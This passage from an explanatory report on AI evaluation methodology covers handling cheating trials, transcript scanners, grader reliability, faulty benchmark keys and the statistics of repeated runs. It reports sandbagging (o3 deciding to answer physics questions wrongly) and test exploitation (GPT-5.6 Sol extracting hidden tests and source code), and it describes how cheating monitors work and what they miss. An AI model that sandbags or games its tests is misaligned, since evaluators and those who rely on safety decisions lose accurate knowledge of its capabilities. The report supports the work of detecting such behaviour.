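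Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends discarding such trials when they are rare. When they are common, a judging model can mark them as failures automatically.

CAISI also repaired its tests by taking its coding evaluations offline and limiting internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations. Under the new CVE-Bench instructions to the model, taking down the server by any other route counts as a failure. A developer that makes such repairs can repeat the affected tasks and get a usable result for each.

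### Signs that the model recognised the test

Reviewers can search transcripts for signs that a model recognised the test, such as the words "test", "scenario" or "safety testing", as Dubois and colleagues suggest. They should also check the environment for clues that the model was being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

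In a case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately get some wrong. Evaluators call this sandbagging, and it is especially worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score counts as a pass.

A model may still have noticed a test even if the transcript never mentions it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI cautioned that the model might be noticing tests less often, or noticing them without saying so.

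Discarding every trial in which the model mentions a test would leave those in which it noticed the test but didn't mention it. Comparing trials with and without such remarks is also risky, because a strange or difficult task could both make the model suspect a test and cause it to fail. If the reviewer finds a clue such as the file path, the developer can remove it, repeat the whole run and compare the results. If there are signs of sandbagging and the run can't be repaired, the developer should treat 46% as a lower bound on the model's ability.

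### Searching transcripts with language models

Some evaluations use 100 million tokens or more on a single task, according to Mohl and colleagues, so people can't read everything. A scanner is a program that searches transcripts for a pattern. *Transect* distinguishes structural scanners, which extract recorded facts such as whether a person intervened during the run, from judged scanners, which ask a language model to classify what happened.

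CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a scanner that uses three models to review transcripts. Each model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It then rates its confidence from 1 to 10, gives a justification and cites the relevant messages by number. CAISI reported cases where the models' average confidence was at least 5.

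CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, and might flag every internet search, because people could remove false alarms but would never see a case the scanner missed. The people who checked the flags also stored their verdicts so that CAISI could test later versions of the scanner on the same cases. Giving the scanner the intended solutions made it considerably more reliable.

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with its output. The sample must include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody can estimate how much it misses. Ideally, the labelers do not see the scanner's output first.

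Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the fault, and recall is the share of faulty transcripts that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal scanner on 400 samples. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for separating refusals from other trials, and it chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because a single researcher supplied the labels, and the team refined its definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the results and then checked the scanner against the same set. It is also unclear which model the scanner used, since the paper names GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

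Refusals are relatively easy to classify. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four harder problems: models having access to the answer, failing tools, answers that a model could guess, and unclear answer formats. They finalized the scanners before testing them on new transcripts. People reviewed 742 of those transcripts. The F1 score was 0.74 when GPT-5.4 was used to detect guessable answers, but only 0.14 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to detect failing tools. Sonnet detected 17% of the tool failures that people identified.

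Part of the difficulty was that the scanners lacked context. CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose, and the scanners flagged this as a fault. The human labels are not perfect either, because the reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts while labeling.

Kirgis and colleagues found that scanners were better at catching faults than at avoiding false alarms. GPT-5 had 92% recall and 66% precision when measured against the team's own check of τ-Bench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 96% recall and 73% precision. A team at Amazon independently checked the benchmark and disagreed with the human reviewers on 9 of the 50 tasks.

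A developer can use scanners to decide what people should read first, but shouldn't let scanners remove trials unsupervised. The developer should also allow for the cases that scanners miss. If a scanner has 70% recall and people confirm seven of its flags, there are probably closer to ten cases.

### What each choice does to a reading

Suppose another test has 60 tasks and the same limit of 50%. The model passes 30 tasks, but the reviewer finds that nine of those passes came from cheating. Another six trials crashed, and the remaining 24 were ordinary failures. The developer can now report any of these readings:

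| Cheating trials | Crashed trials | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Count as failures | 21/60 | 35% |
| Count as failures | Discard | 21/54 | 39% |
| Discard | Discard | 21/45 | 47% |
| Count as successes | Count as failures | 30/60 | 50% |
| Count as successes | Discard | 30/54 | 56% |

The model did the same thing in all three cases, but the readings lead to different conclusions. At 35%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 47%, so the model appears to be below the limit. At 47%, the interval runs from 32% to 61%, so the result is borderline. At 50%, the developer would need safeguards if it simply compared the reading with the limit.

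If the developer repairs the tests and repeats the 15 affected trials, the final score could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. If the model passes those trials at the same rate as the other 45, it will pass seven and score 47%, the same as if the developer had discarded the 15 trials. But if the model cheated on the nine tasks because they were unusually hard, it will pass fewer than seven, and discarding the trials would have overstated its ability.

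### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced this problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

The test had more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer. METR estimates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which the rate reaches 50%.

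METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts trials with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same trials as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

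That interval is wide because discarding the trials with cheating left several long tasks with no data. Long tasks show where a capable model starts to fail. With fewer of them, METR had to rely more on shorter tasks. A capable model passes most of those, and that result is compatible with almost any longer horizon. In the 60-task example, discarding trials only made the test smaller, but here it also removed much of the evidence METR needed most.

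METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The 11.3-hour figure counts every detected cheat as a task the model could not do, though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The 270-hour figure counts exploiting a test as doing the work, and it is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three figures depend on how well METR detected cheating. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

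The most direct remedy would be to close the loopholes and repeat the long tasks. But that takes time, and AISI warns that fast release schedules may not leave outside testers enough for thorough checks. METR had to rely on other evidence for its conclusions about the model's risk.

### One rule for passes and failures

As with broken tasks, a reviewer who looks for invalid trials only among the passes, or only among the failures, will bias the pass rate. Suppose four of the developer's 54 failures were crashes and four of its 46 passes were lucky guesses. Excluding only the crashes gives 46 of 96, or 48%. Excluding only the lucky guesses gives 42 of 96, or 44%. Excluding both gives 42 of 92, or about 46%, which is close to the original rate.

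A developer that wants to advertise a capable model has a reason to excuse failures and keep lucky passes. The incentive is reversed in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a high score can mean having to add safeguards. If the cut-off for safeguards is 46% and testing has to stop, choosing between scores of 44% and 48% determines whether the developer has to add them.

METR wanted to keep testers from underestimating a dangerous model, so its 2024 guidelines made it easier to dismiss a failure as spurious than a success. It also warned that exclusions should not lower the total score. After a suspicious success, a tester could change the task and run it again only if there was a clear bug or if a new trial with people showed that the task was easier than expected. METR worried that someone could game a test by calling too many successes spurious.

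That worry was reasonable, but keeping every success would have put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon above 270 hours. It seems better to apply the same standard of validity to passes and failures, and to account for some mistakes being worse than others when deciding how to act on the result.

The developer's written rule already defines an invalid trial the same way for passes and failures. The reviewer must also search both equally hard for invalid trials. Someone who reads all 54 failures but only ten of the passes will find more reasons to excuse failures, even if the rule is neutral.

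Where possible, the person sorting the trials should not know the total or how close it is to the limit. Hiding each trial's result as well would be stricter, but it isn't always practical. CAISI's reviewing models struggled to tell whether a trial had passed, so CAISI gave them the scores. In a test of only 100 tasks, a reviewer who sees every result can work out the total. The developer can make this harder by splitting the transcripts between several people or mixing in transcripts from other models.

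## Grading the stored outputs again

After dealing with any invalid trials, the developer must still check whether the remaining verdicts are right. Re-grading the stored outputs takes fewer resources than re-running the test, and it keeps the tested model's outputs fixed, so any change in the result comes from the grader. If the developer re-ran the test first, the model's answers and the grader's mistakes would both vary, and nobody could separate their effects on the result.

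A program usually gives the same verdict each time it grades the same output, but a language model may not. Suppose each of the developer's 100 tasks ends with a written explanation of a security flaw, and a language model grades each one as right or wrong.

### Repeating the grade and adding a second grader

The developer first saves a read-only copy of everything the grader looked at, including any files the tested model changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the grading model's logs as well as the tested model's. Without the grading model's logs, it is hard to find out why a verdict changed.

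The same grader then scores the stored outputs again with the same instructions. If it changes three verdicts from fail to pass and one from pass to fail, the pass rate rises from 46% to 48%, even though the outputs haven't changed. Taking the majority verdict from several gradings makes the result steadier, but it doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

A different grader is more likely to expose those mistakes. Messing had three language models judge 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety test, and estimated the sources of uncertainty in the average score. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and graders' disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. Noise from repeating the same grading call contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings of the prompt instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times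 the cost. A much larger design with eight repeats, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%.

A developer with a small budget should rerun the first grader once or twice to find verdicts that flip, and spend the rest on other graders. The developer's written rule should name those graders too.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the first grader passes 46 of the 100 outputs and the second passes 50. They both pass 43 and both fail 47, so they agree on 90. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

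κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned the same number of passes and fails as before, but at random. In the example, pₑ = 0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.50, so κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. In Messing's safety test, 94% of ratings were "safe". Two graders who each gave that verdict to a random 94% of answers would agree about 89% of the time, but their kappa would be zero.

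Evaluators also use kappa to measure agreement between machine and human graders. In *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional Chinese expressions, the majority vote of three language models matched human judgments on 87% of 100 sampled explanations, with a kappa of about 0.79.

A high kappa isn't enough to settle a result near a limit. The developer's two graders have a kappa of 0.80, but one puts the model at 46% and the other at 50%, which is high enough to require safeguards. Kappa doesn't show which grader is right, or whether their mistakes tend to raise or lower the score.

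### How grader errors move a reading

For that, the developer needs two error rates. The false-fail rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the grader fails. The false-pass rate, g, is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. If the model's true success rate is p, the expected reading is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

For a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, this gives:

| False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Expected reading |
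|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 2% | 46% |
| 2% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

A strict grader could therefore turn a true rate of 50% into the developer's reading of 46%. The developer can also work backwards from a reading to the true rate, using p = (reading − g) / (1 − f − g). A reading of 46% corresponds to a true rate of 50% with the strict grader in the second row and about 41% with the lenient grader in the third.

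In the last row, the errors cancel out only because half the outputs are correct. If 30% were correct, the same grader would mark 34% correct on average.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports results for three language models that graded roughly 1,000 short answers with a fixed pass mark. GPT wrongly passed 77 answers and wrongly failed 77, so its number of passes was exactly right despite 154 errors. Qianwen made only 15 more errors, but it wrongly passed 44 answers and wrongly failed 125, which lowered the pass rate by about 8 points. Combining the three models' grades still lowered the pass rate by about 5 points. A shift of that size can change a decision when the result is near a limit, so it isn't safe to assume that a panel of graders will average out its members' errors.

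### Sending answers to people

People should decide the grades for the ten outputs on which the developer's graders disagree. They should also grade a random sample of the other 90, because language models can make the same mistake. In the short-answer study, the three models disagreed on 155 answers and were all wrong on another 89, which a review of only the disagreements would have missed.

The reviewers shouldn't know how either grader graded an output or which model wrote it. The developer can remove the names, shuffle the outputs, and mix those the graders disagreed on with those they agreed on. If two reviewers grade each output independently and a third settles any differences, the developer also learns how often reviewers agree with each other.

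Suppose the reviewers pass seven of the ten disputed outputs. With the 43 that both graders passed, that makes 50 passes out of 100. The reviewers also check 30 of the 90 outputs the graders agreed on and find one correct output that both had failed. Each sampled output represents three, so the estimated pass rate rises from 50% to 53%.

That last step is unreliable because it depends on a single output. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 17%. With only 100 outputs, the developer should have people check all 90 agreements. In any case, readings of 50% and 53% are both within the guard band from 40% to 60%, so under its rule the developer still has to do four more runs, which it can now do with a corrected grader.

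### Prediction-powered inference

For larger tests, people can't grade everything. Prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests for tests with machine graders, uses a small human-graded sample to correct a large machine-graded one. In its simplest form,

corrected reading = machine's pass rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) on the sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

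Suppose a language model grades 2,000 answers and passes 46% of them. People grade a random 200 of those answers and find 12 that the model wrongly failed and four that it wrongly passed. The model therefore passed eight too few answers in the sample, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4 points. Using only the 200 human grades would have given an interval of about plus or minus 7 points.

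The gain depends on the machine grader being reasonably accurate. If it misgraded about a quarter of the answers, the corrected reading would be no more precise than the human grades alone. The 200 answers that people grade must also be a random sample. If people graded only the answers on which two machine graders disagreed, the formula would apply the error rate for hard cases to all 2,000.

### Faulty keys and tests

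When the answer key is wrong, even careful graders who follow it repeat the error. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key has "4".

Several widely used tests turned out to have many such faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing problems and uses hidden tests to check each repair. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults.

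In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a working repair failed if it had no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests for three.

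About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But models could pass some of the faulty problems if they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it drew on the software's release notes to guess an unstated requirement. Faulty tests were lowering scores while training on the material was raising them, and re-grading the stored outputs cannot undo the effect of training.

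OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited SWE-bench Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

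A model could still pass some of the tasks labeled "broken". The best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so even if that model solved all 531 tasks outside the agents' list, it must have passed at least 56 on the list. Some of these may have had tests that were too easy. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

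Epoch AI, a research organisation, found even more errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch had earlier described a second review of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together, these were 42% of the original 350. The two reviews may not have counted errors in the same way, but the gap is large enough to suggest the expert reviewers had missed many. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar.

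MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, had a smaller problem. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and found 69 where all 12 agreed on an answer that differed from the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review, had already covered 34 of the 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases, so the wrong keys lowered every model's score by about one percentage point. That would rarely matter for a score of 46%, but it could change the order of two models that both score above 90%.

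### Auditing only what models fail

The 59.4% figure applies to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, so we can infer little from it about the other 362. An audit that starts from models' failures mostly finds errors that lower scores, as the search for faulty τ-Bench tasks did. Tests that accept incomplete repairs would mostly be among the problems OpenAI did not audit, so a score corrected from this audit will almost always go up.

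Yue and Vance's method has the same limitation. It can't find a wrong key if even one model agrees with it. Experts had already identified 85 wrong keys, and only 34 of them were keys that all 12 models disagreed with, so the method would have missed the other 51.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a better-designed audit of medical questions. The audit covered 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 solved. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys without knowing which group a question came from or how any model had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked each objection.

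Of 136 objections, 125 survived. The questions they covered included 65 of the 107 that every model missed and none of the 60 that every model solved. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed their ranking. Finding no faults in the sample of 60 solved questions makes it more credible that the correction was not one-sided, but up to about 5% of solved questions could still be faulty. The auditor is also a language model, so it may share a mistaken belief with the models that chose the wrong key.

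Uneven audits can also favour particular models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, first checked the rejected answers of only some models. The team then realised that this was unfair to the others, so it reviewed 532 more answers that had each occurred at least six times, accepted three of them, and rescored every experiment with the longer answer key. The wider check changed little, but the team couldn't have known that beforehand.

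Audits can also contain errors. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) checked an outside dataset for repeated exam questions with conflicting keys and found 322 apparent conflicts. The check compared answer letters, but the order of the options varied between copies of the same question. Only one conflict remained when the text of the answers was compared instead.

With only 100 tasks, the developer can audit them all. It can also submit deliberately wrong answers and see whether the grader passes them.

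### The rescoring of ARC-AGI-3

Scores can also change when the answers and the key stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments without instructions, is scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score among the leading models, 0.37%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The best score for the same release later became 0.50%.

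ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level had been the second-best player, who might have been lucky. ARC Prize replaced this with the median player. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would lower an otherwise excellent result less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates both changes to April 14.

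The score for a level is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions. If the baseline rises from 10 actions to 15, a model that took 50 actions goes from 4% to 9% on that level without playing any better.

The increase from 0.37% to 0.50% compares two different models, though. Gemini's score rose from 0.37% to 0.40%, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50% and took the lead. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline and a higher cap can't lower the score of a recorded game, so something else must have changed too. ARC Prize may have run the models again or revised some of the private environments behind these scores. It did release new versions of 15 public games on the same day. With scores this low, a few levels could account for all the differences, so the new ranking is very weak evidence of which model is better.

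### When old and new readings are no longer comparable

If a correction changed only the answer key or the grader, the developer can re-grade the stored outputs of every model it wants to compare. If the correction removed tasks, the developer can recalculate the old scores without them. But if it changed the wording of a task or the environment, the old models have to attempt the task again, because their stored outputs were answers to a different question.

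*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the team cautiously removed a faulty question instead of applying scores for the old key to a new answer. Epoch had changed too many problems to remove them all, so it ran a selection of earlier models on the corrected set. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected problems with an old model's score on the original ones would count Epoch's corrections as progress in AI.

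The Network recommends version numbers for tests, with a new major version after a significant change in design. A developer should state which version a limit applies to, because correcting the test can change what the limit means. Suppose the developer set the limit at 50% because human experts had solved 50 of the 100 tasks. It then removes the five broken tasks from the earlier example, which the experts couldn't solve either. The model's score rises to 48%, but the experts' rises to 53%. If the developer keeps the limit at 50%, the model will seem closer to expert performance than it is.

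## How many times to run the test again

Suppose the developer has repaired the faults and corrected the grader, and the first reading is still 46%. The developer's written rule now requires four more runs on the same 100 tasks. Those runs help a lot in settling a claim about these 100 tasks, but only a little in settling a claim about tasks of this kind in general.

### Where the variance comes from

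Each task has a success rate, pᵢ, the share of trials the model would pass if it attempted the task endlessly. The variance of a single pass-or-fail trial is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for a task the model always passes or always fails and highest, at 0.25, for a task it passes half the time. The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of pᵢ across the tasks.

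If the model attempts each task K times, the noise in a task's average falls to σ_w²/K. The task's own success rate doesn't change, however often the model repeats it. If the developer regards the task as one draw from a large pool of similar tasks, another draw could have been easier or harder, which adds σ_b². Averaging over n unrelated tasks divides the total by n, so for a claim about tasks of this kind,

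variance of the reading = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n.

For a claim about these tasks alone, there is no chance involved in which tasks the test contains. The σ_b² term drops out:

variance of the reading = σ_w² / (K × n).

The square root of either variance is the standard error. In the formula for tasks in general, adding runs shrinks only the σ_w² term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

### Five runs of the developer's test

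Suppose the between-item variance is 0.15 and the within-item variance is 0.098. A test would have almost exactly these values if the model always passed 26 of the 100 tasks, never passed 34, and passed the other 40 half the time. If the average stays at 46%, the half-widths in percentage points are:

| Runs | Tasks of this kind | These 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
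| 3 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Endless | 7.6 | 0 |

After five runs, the interval for these 100 tasks is about 43% to 49%, so the developer can conclude that the model scores below 50% on them. The interval for tasks of this kind in general is still about 38% to 54%. No number of further runs would bring its upper end below 50%, because its half-width never falls below 7.6 points and the measured score is only 4 points below the limit.

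To settle the claim about tasks in general with five runs, the developer would need about 408 tasks, assuming the average stays at 46% on the new ones. If the average rose to 48%, it would be half as far from the limit, so the developer would need four times as many tasks, about 1,630. The new tasks also have to be unrelated to the old ones and to each other.

The developer's rule sets the limit at a 50% success rate "across the tasks", which could mean these particular tasks or the wider set of tasks they represent. The wider interval is the relevant one because the developer's safety framework covers what the model could do to real software, although a limit based on how human experts did on these tasks could reasonably apply to them alone. With the wider interval, a 46% success rate after five runs still doesn't settle whether the model reaches the limit. If the developer had done this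 arithmetic before writing the rule, it would probably have planned for new tasks instead of four re-runs.

### Estimating the variances from two or three runs

It takes two runs to estimate the two variances separately, because a single pass or fail on a task doesn't show whether the model would get the same result again. Suppose the model passes 46 of 100 tasks in each run, including 36 that it passes both times. The results then differ on 20 tasks, ten passed only in the first run and ten only in the second. For a task with success rate p, two trials differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one trial. The estimated within-item variance is therefore half of 0.20, or 0.10.

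To find the between-item variance, the developer takes each task's average over the two runs. The average is 1 for 36 tasks, 0.5 for 20 and 0 for 44, which gives a variance of about 0.20. Some of this is trial noise that two runs haven't averaged away. Subtracting that noise, 0.10/2, leaves about 0.15.

With K runs, if p̂ᵢ is the share of trials the model passed on task i, the estimates are:

σ_w² = average of [K/(K − 1)] × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

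σ_b² = variance of the p̂ᵢ − σ_w²/K

With three runs per task, each task with mixed results has a variance of 1/3, and the rest have a variance of 0. The developer averages these variances across tasks, so about 29 mixed tasks out of 100 would give a within-item variance of 0.098.

The factor K/(K − 1) is easy to forget, but without it the example's two runs would give a within-item variance of 0.05 instead of 0.10. Adding tasks would not help, because the same bias would affect every task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tested a correction of this kind on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimated data variance for the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

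Estimating a test's noise from its individual questions is more precise than estimating it from how much the run totals vary, because using only the totals discards most of the data. In a simulation from the same paper, with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on individual questions. Five totals that are close together are therefore weak evidence that a test has little noise.

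### How much repetition helps in practice

The benefit of repeating a test depends on how often a model's results change from one run to the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this with 16 models and 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that judges submitted code automatically. They ran each model on each problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in total. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little variation for repeated runs to average out.

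Compared with a single run, repeating the test can divide the variance by at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. For the median model the ceiling was 1.34, so more runs could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. For the model with the noisiest answers, the limit was 23%. The developer's example has a ceiling of 1.65, near the top of the range in the study, so its interval can narrow by at most 22%.

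A short pilot is enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half the problems to predict the ceiling on the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.16, because the remaining error came from how the problems were split.

These values may not apply to other tests. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would usually make their answers vary more. A test with more problems of middling difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. Each trial was a single attempt to write a program, whereas an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more chances to succeed on one run and fail on the next.

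Two tests with the same average score can benefit differently from repeated runs. NIST's *New Report* summarises a report on statistical models, for which NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks. It describes two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models scored roughly 83% on both. On questions about simple tables, they were fairly consistent when they repeated a question, but their success varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, they were less consistent across repeats, but their success varied less between questions. An evaluator would therefore learn more by repeating the logic questions and by adding new table questions.

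NIST also compared ways of calculating intervals. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for the wider population of questions but much too wide for the benchmark alone. The developer's table shows the same gap after one run, with 9.8 points for the wider population and 6.1 for the benchmark alone.

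NIST's preferred alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution and estimates the difficulties together with the models' abilities. In NIST's data, it gave similar scores with narrower intervals for the wider universe of questions. The added precision comes from further assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, so when a result is near a limit, the evaluator should check that the verdict doesn't depend on them.

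Both variance formulas assume that the tasks in a run don't all go well or badly together. If a provider served a weaker version of the model for a day, results on every task in that day's run would suffer, and adding tasks to the run would not average this out. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked at this in *ReasonBENCH* with 30 runs of each configuration, across 12 models, ten reasoning strategies and six sets of tasks. They chose 30 because about nine runs were enough to detect meaningful variation, and by 30 the typical 95% interval for a score was less than two points wide.

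Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in their data, which supports the assumption. Tasks, systems, runs and token use together left about a quarter of the variance unexplained. That quarter presumably includes variation between trials of the same item, so repeated trials may disagree even though whole runs differ little.

### Comparing two models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about repetition. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, it finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging over repeated answers helps a great deal. The conclusions differ because the paper compares models with each other on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. That variation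 doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a fixed limit of 50%, because the limit stays the same however hard the questions are.

Suppose the developer compares its model with an older one that has the same two variances, and the correlation between their success rates on individual tasks is 0.9. The between-item variance of the difference is then 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03, and the within-item variance is 2 × 0.098 = 0.196. With one run of each model, the interval for the difference is plus or minus 9.3 points. Five runs of each narrow it to plus or minus 5.2. When the developer compared its model with the fixed limit, five runs narrowed the interval only from 9.8 points to 8.1.

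The paper's figures for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, follow the same pattern. Two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model answers each problem once and the results aren't matched problem by problem. Matching the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

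The balance between data noise and prediction noise also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, although the total stayed about the same. So an evaluator who changes the temperature has to estimate the variances again.

### Counting repeats as new tasks

After five runs of the 100 tasks, the correct interval is plus or minus 8.1 points for a claim about tasks of this kind, and plus or minus 2.7 points for a claim about these 100 tasks. If the developer counts all 500 results as n = 500 in the simple formula for the standard error, it gets plus or minus 4.4 points, which is too narrow for the first claim and too wide for the second.

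The formula treats five attempts at one task as if they were attempts at five different tasks. If the model can't repair the login page, a tester learns almost nothing about how it would do on other pages from four more failures on that one. The mistake gets worse with more runs. With 50 runs, the pooled interval would be plus or minus 1.4 points, but the correct interval for tasks of this kind can't be narrower than plus or minus 7.6.

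Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size in their data. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With intervals that kept each problem's runs together, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models were too close to separate.

Near a limit, pooling can produce a false pass. Suppose a model's true rate on tasks of this kind is exactly at the 50% limit, and the developer pools ten runs of its 100 tasks. With variances like those in the example, the developer would wrongly conclude about 22% of the time that the model was below the limit, compared with 2.5% of the time using a correct 95% interval.

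A simple remedy is to average the runs for each task first and then calculate the standard error from the 100 task averages. This gives the right interval for tasks of this kind, however many runs there are. If the developer wants an interval for only these 100 tasks, it needs the estimate of within-item variance.

### More runs or more tasks

If new tasks cost nothing, the developer should run each task once and keep adding tasks. In practice someone has to write each task, check that it can be solved and build a grader for it. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of runs when a new task costs c_p and one trial costs c_g. For a budget B, the number of tasks is n = B/(c_p + K × c_g). Putting this into the variance formula gives

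variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (c_p + K × c_g) / B.

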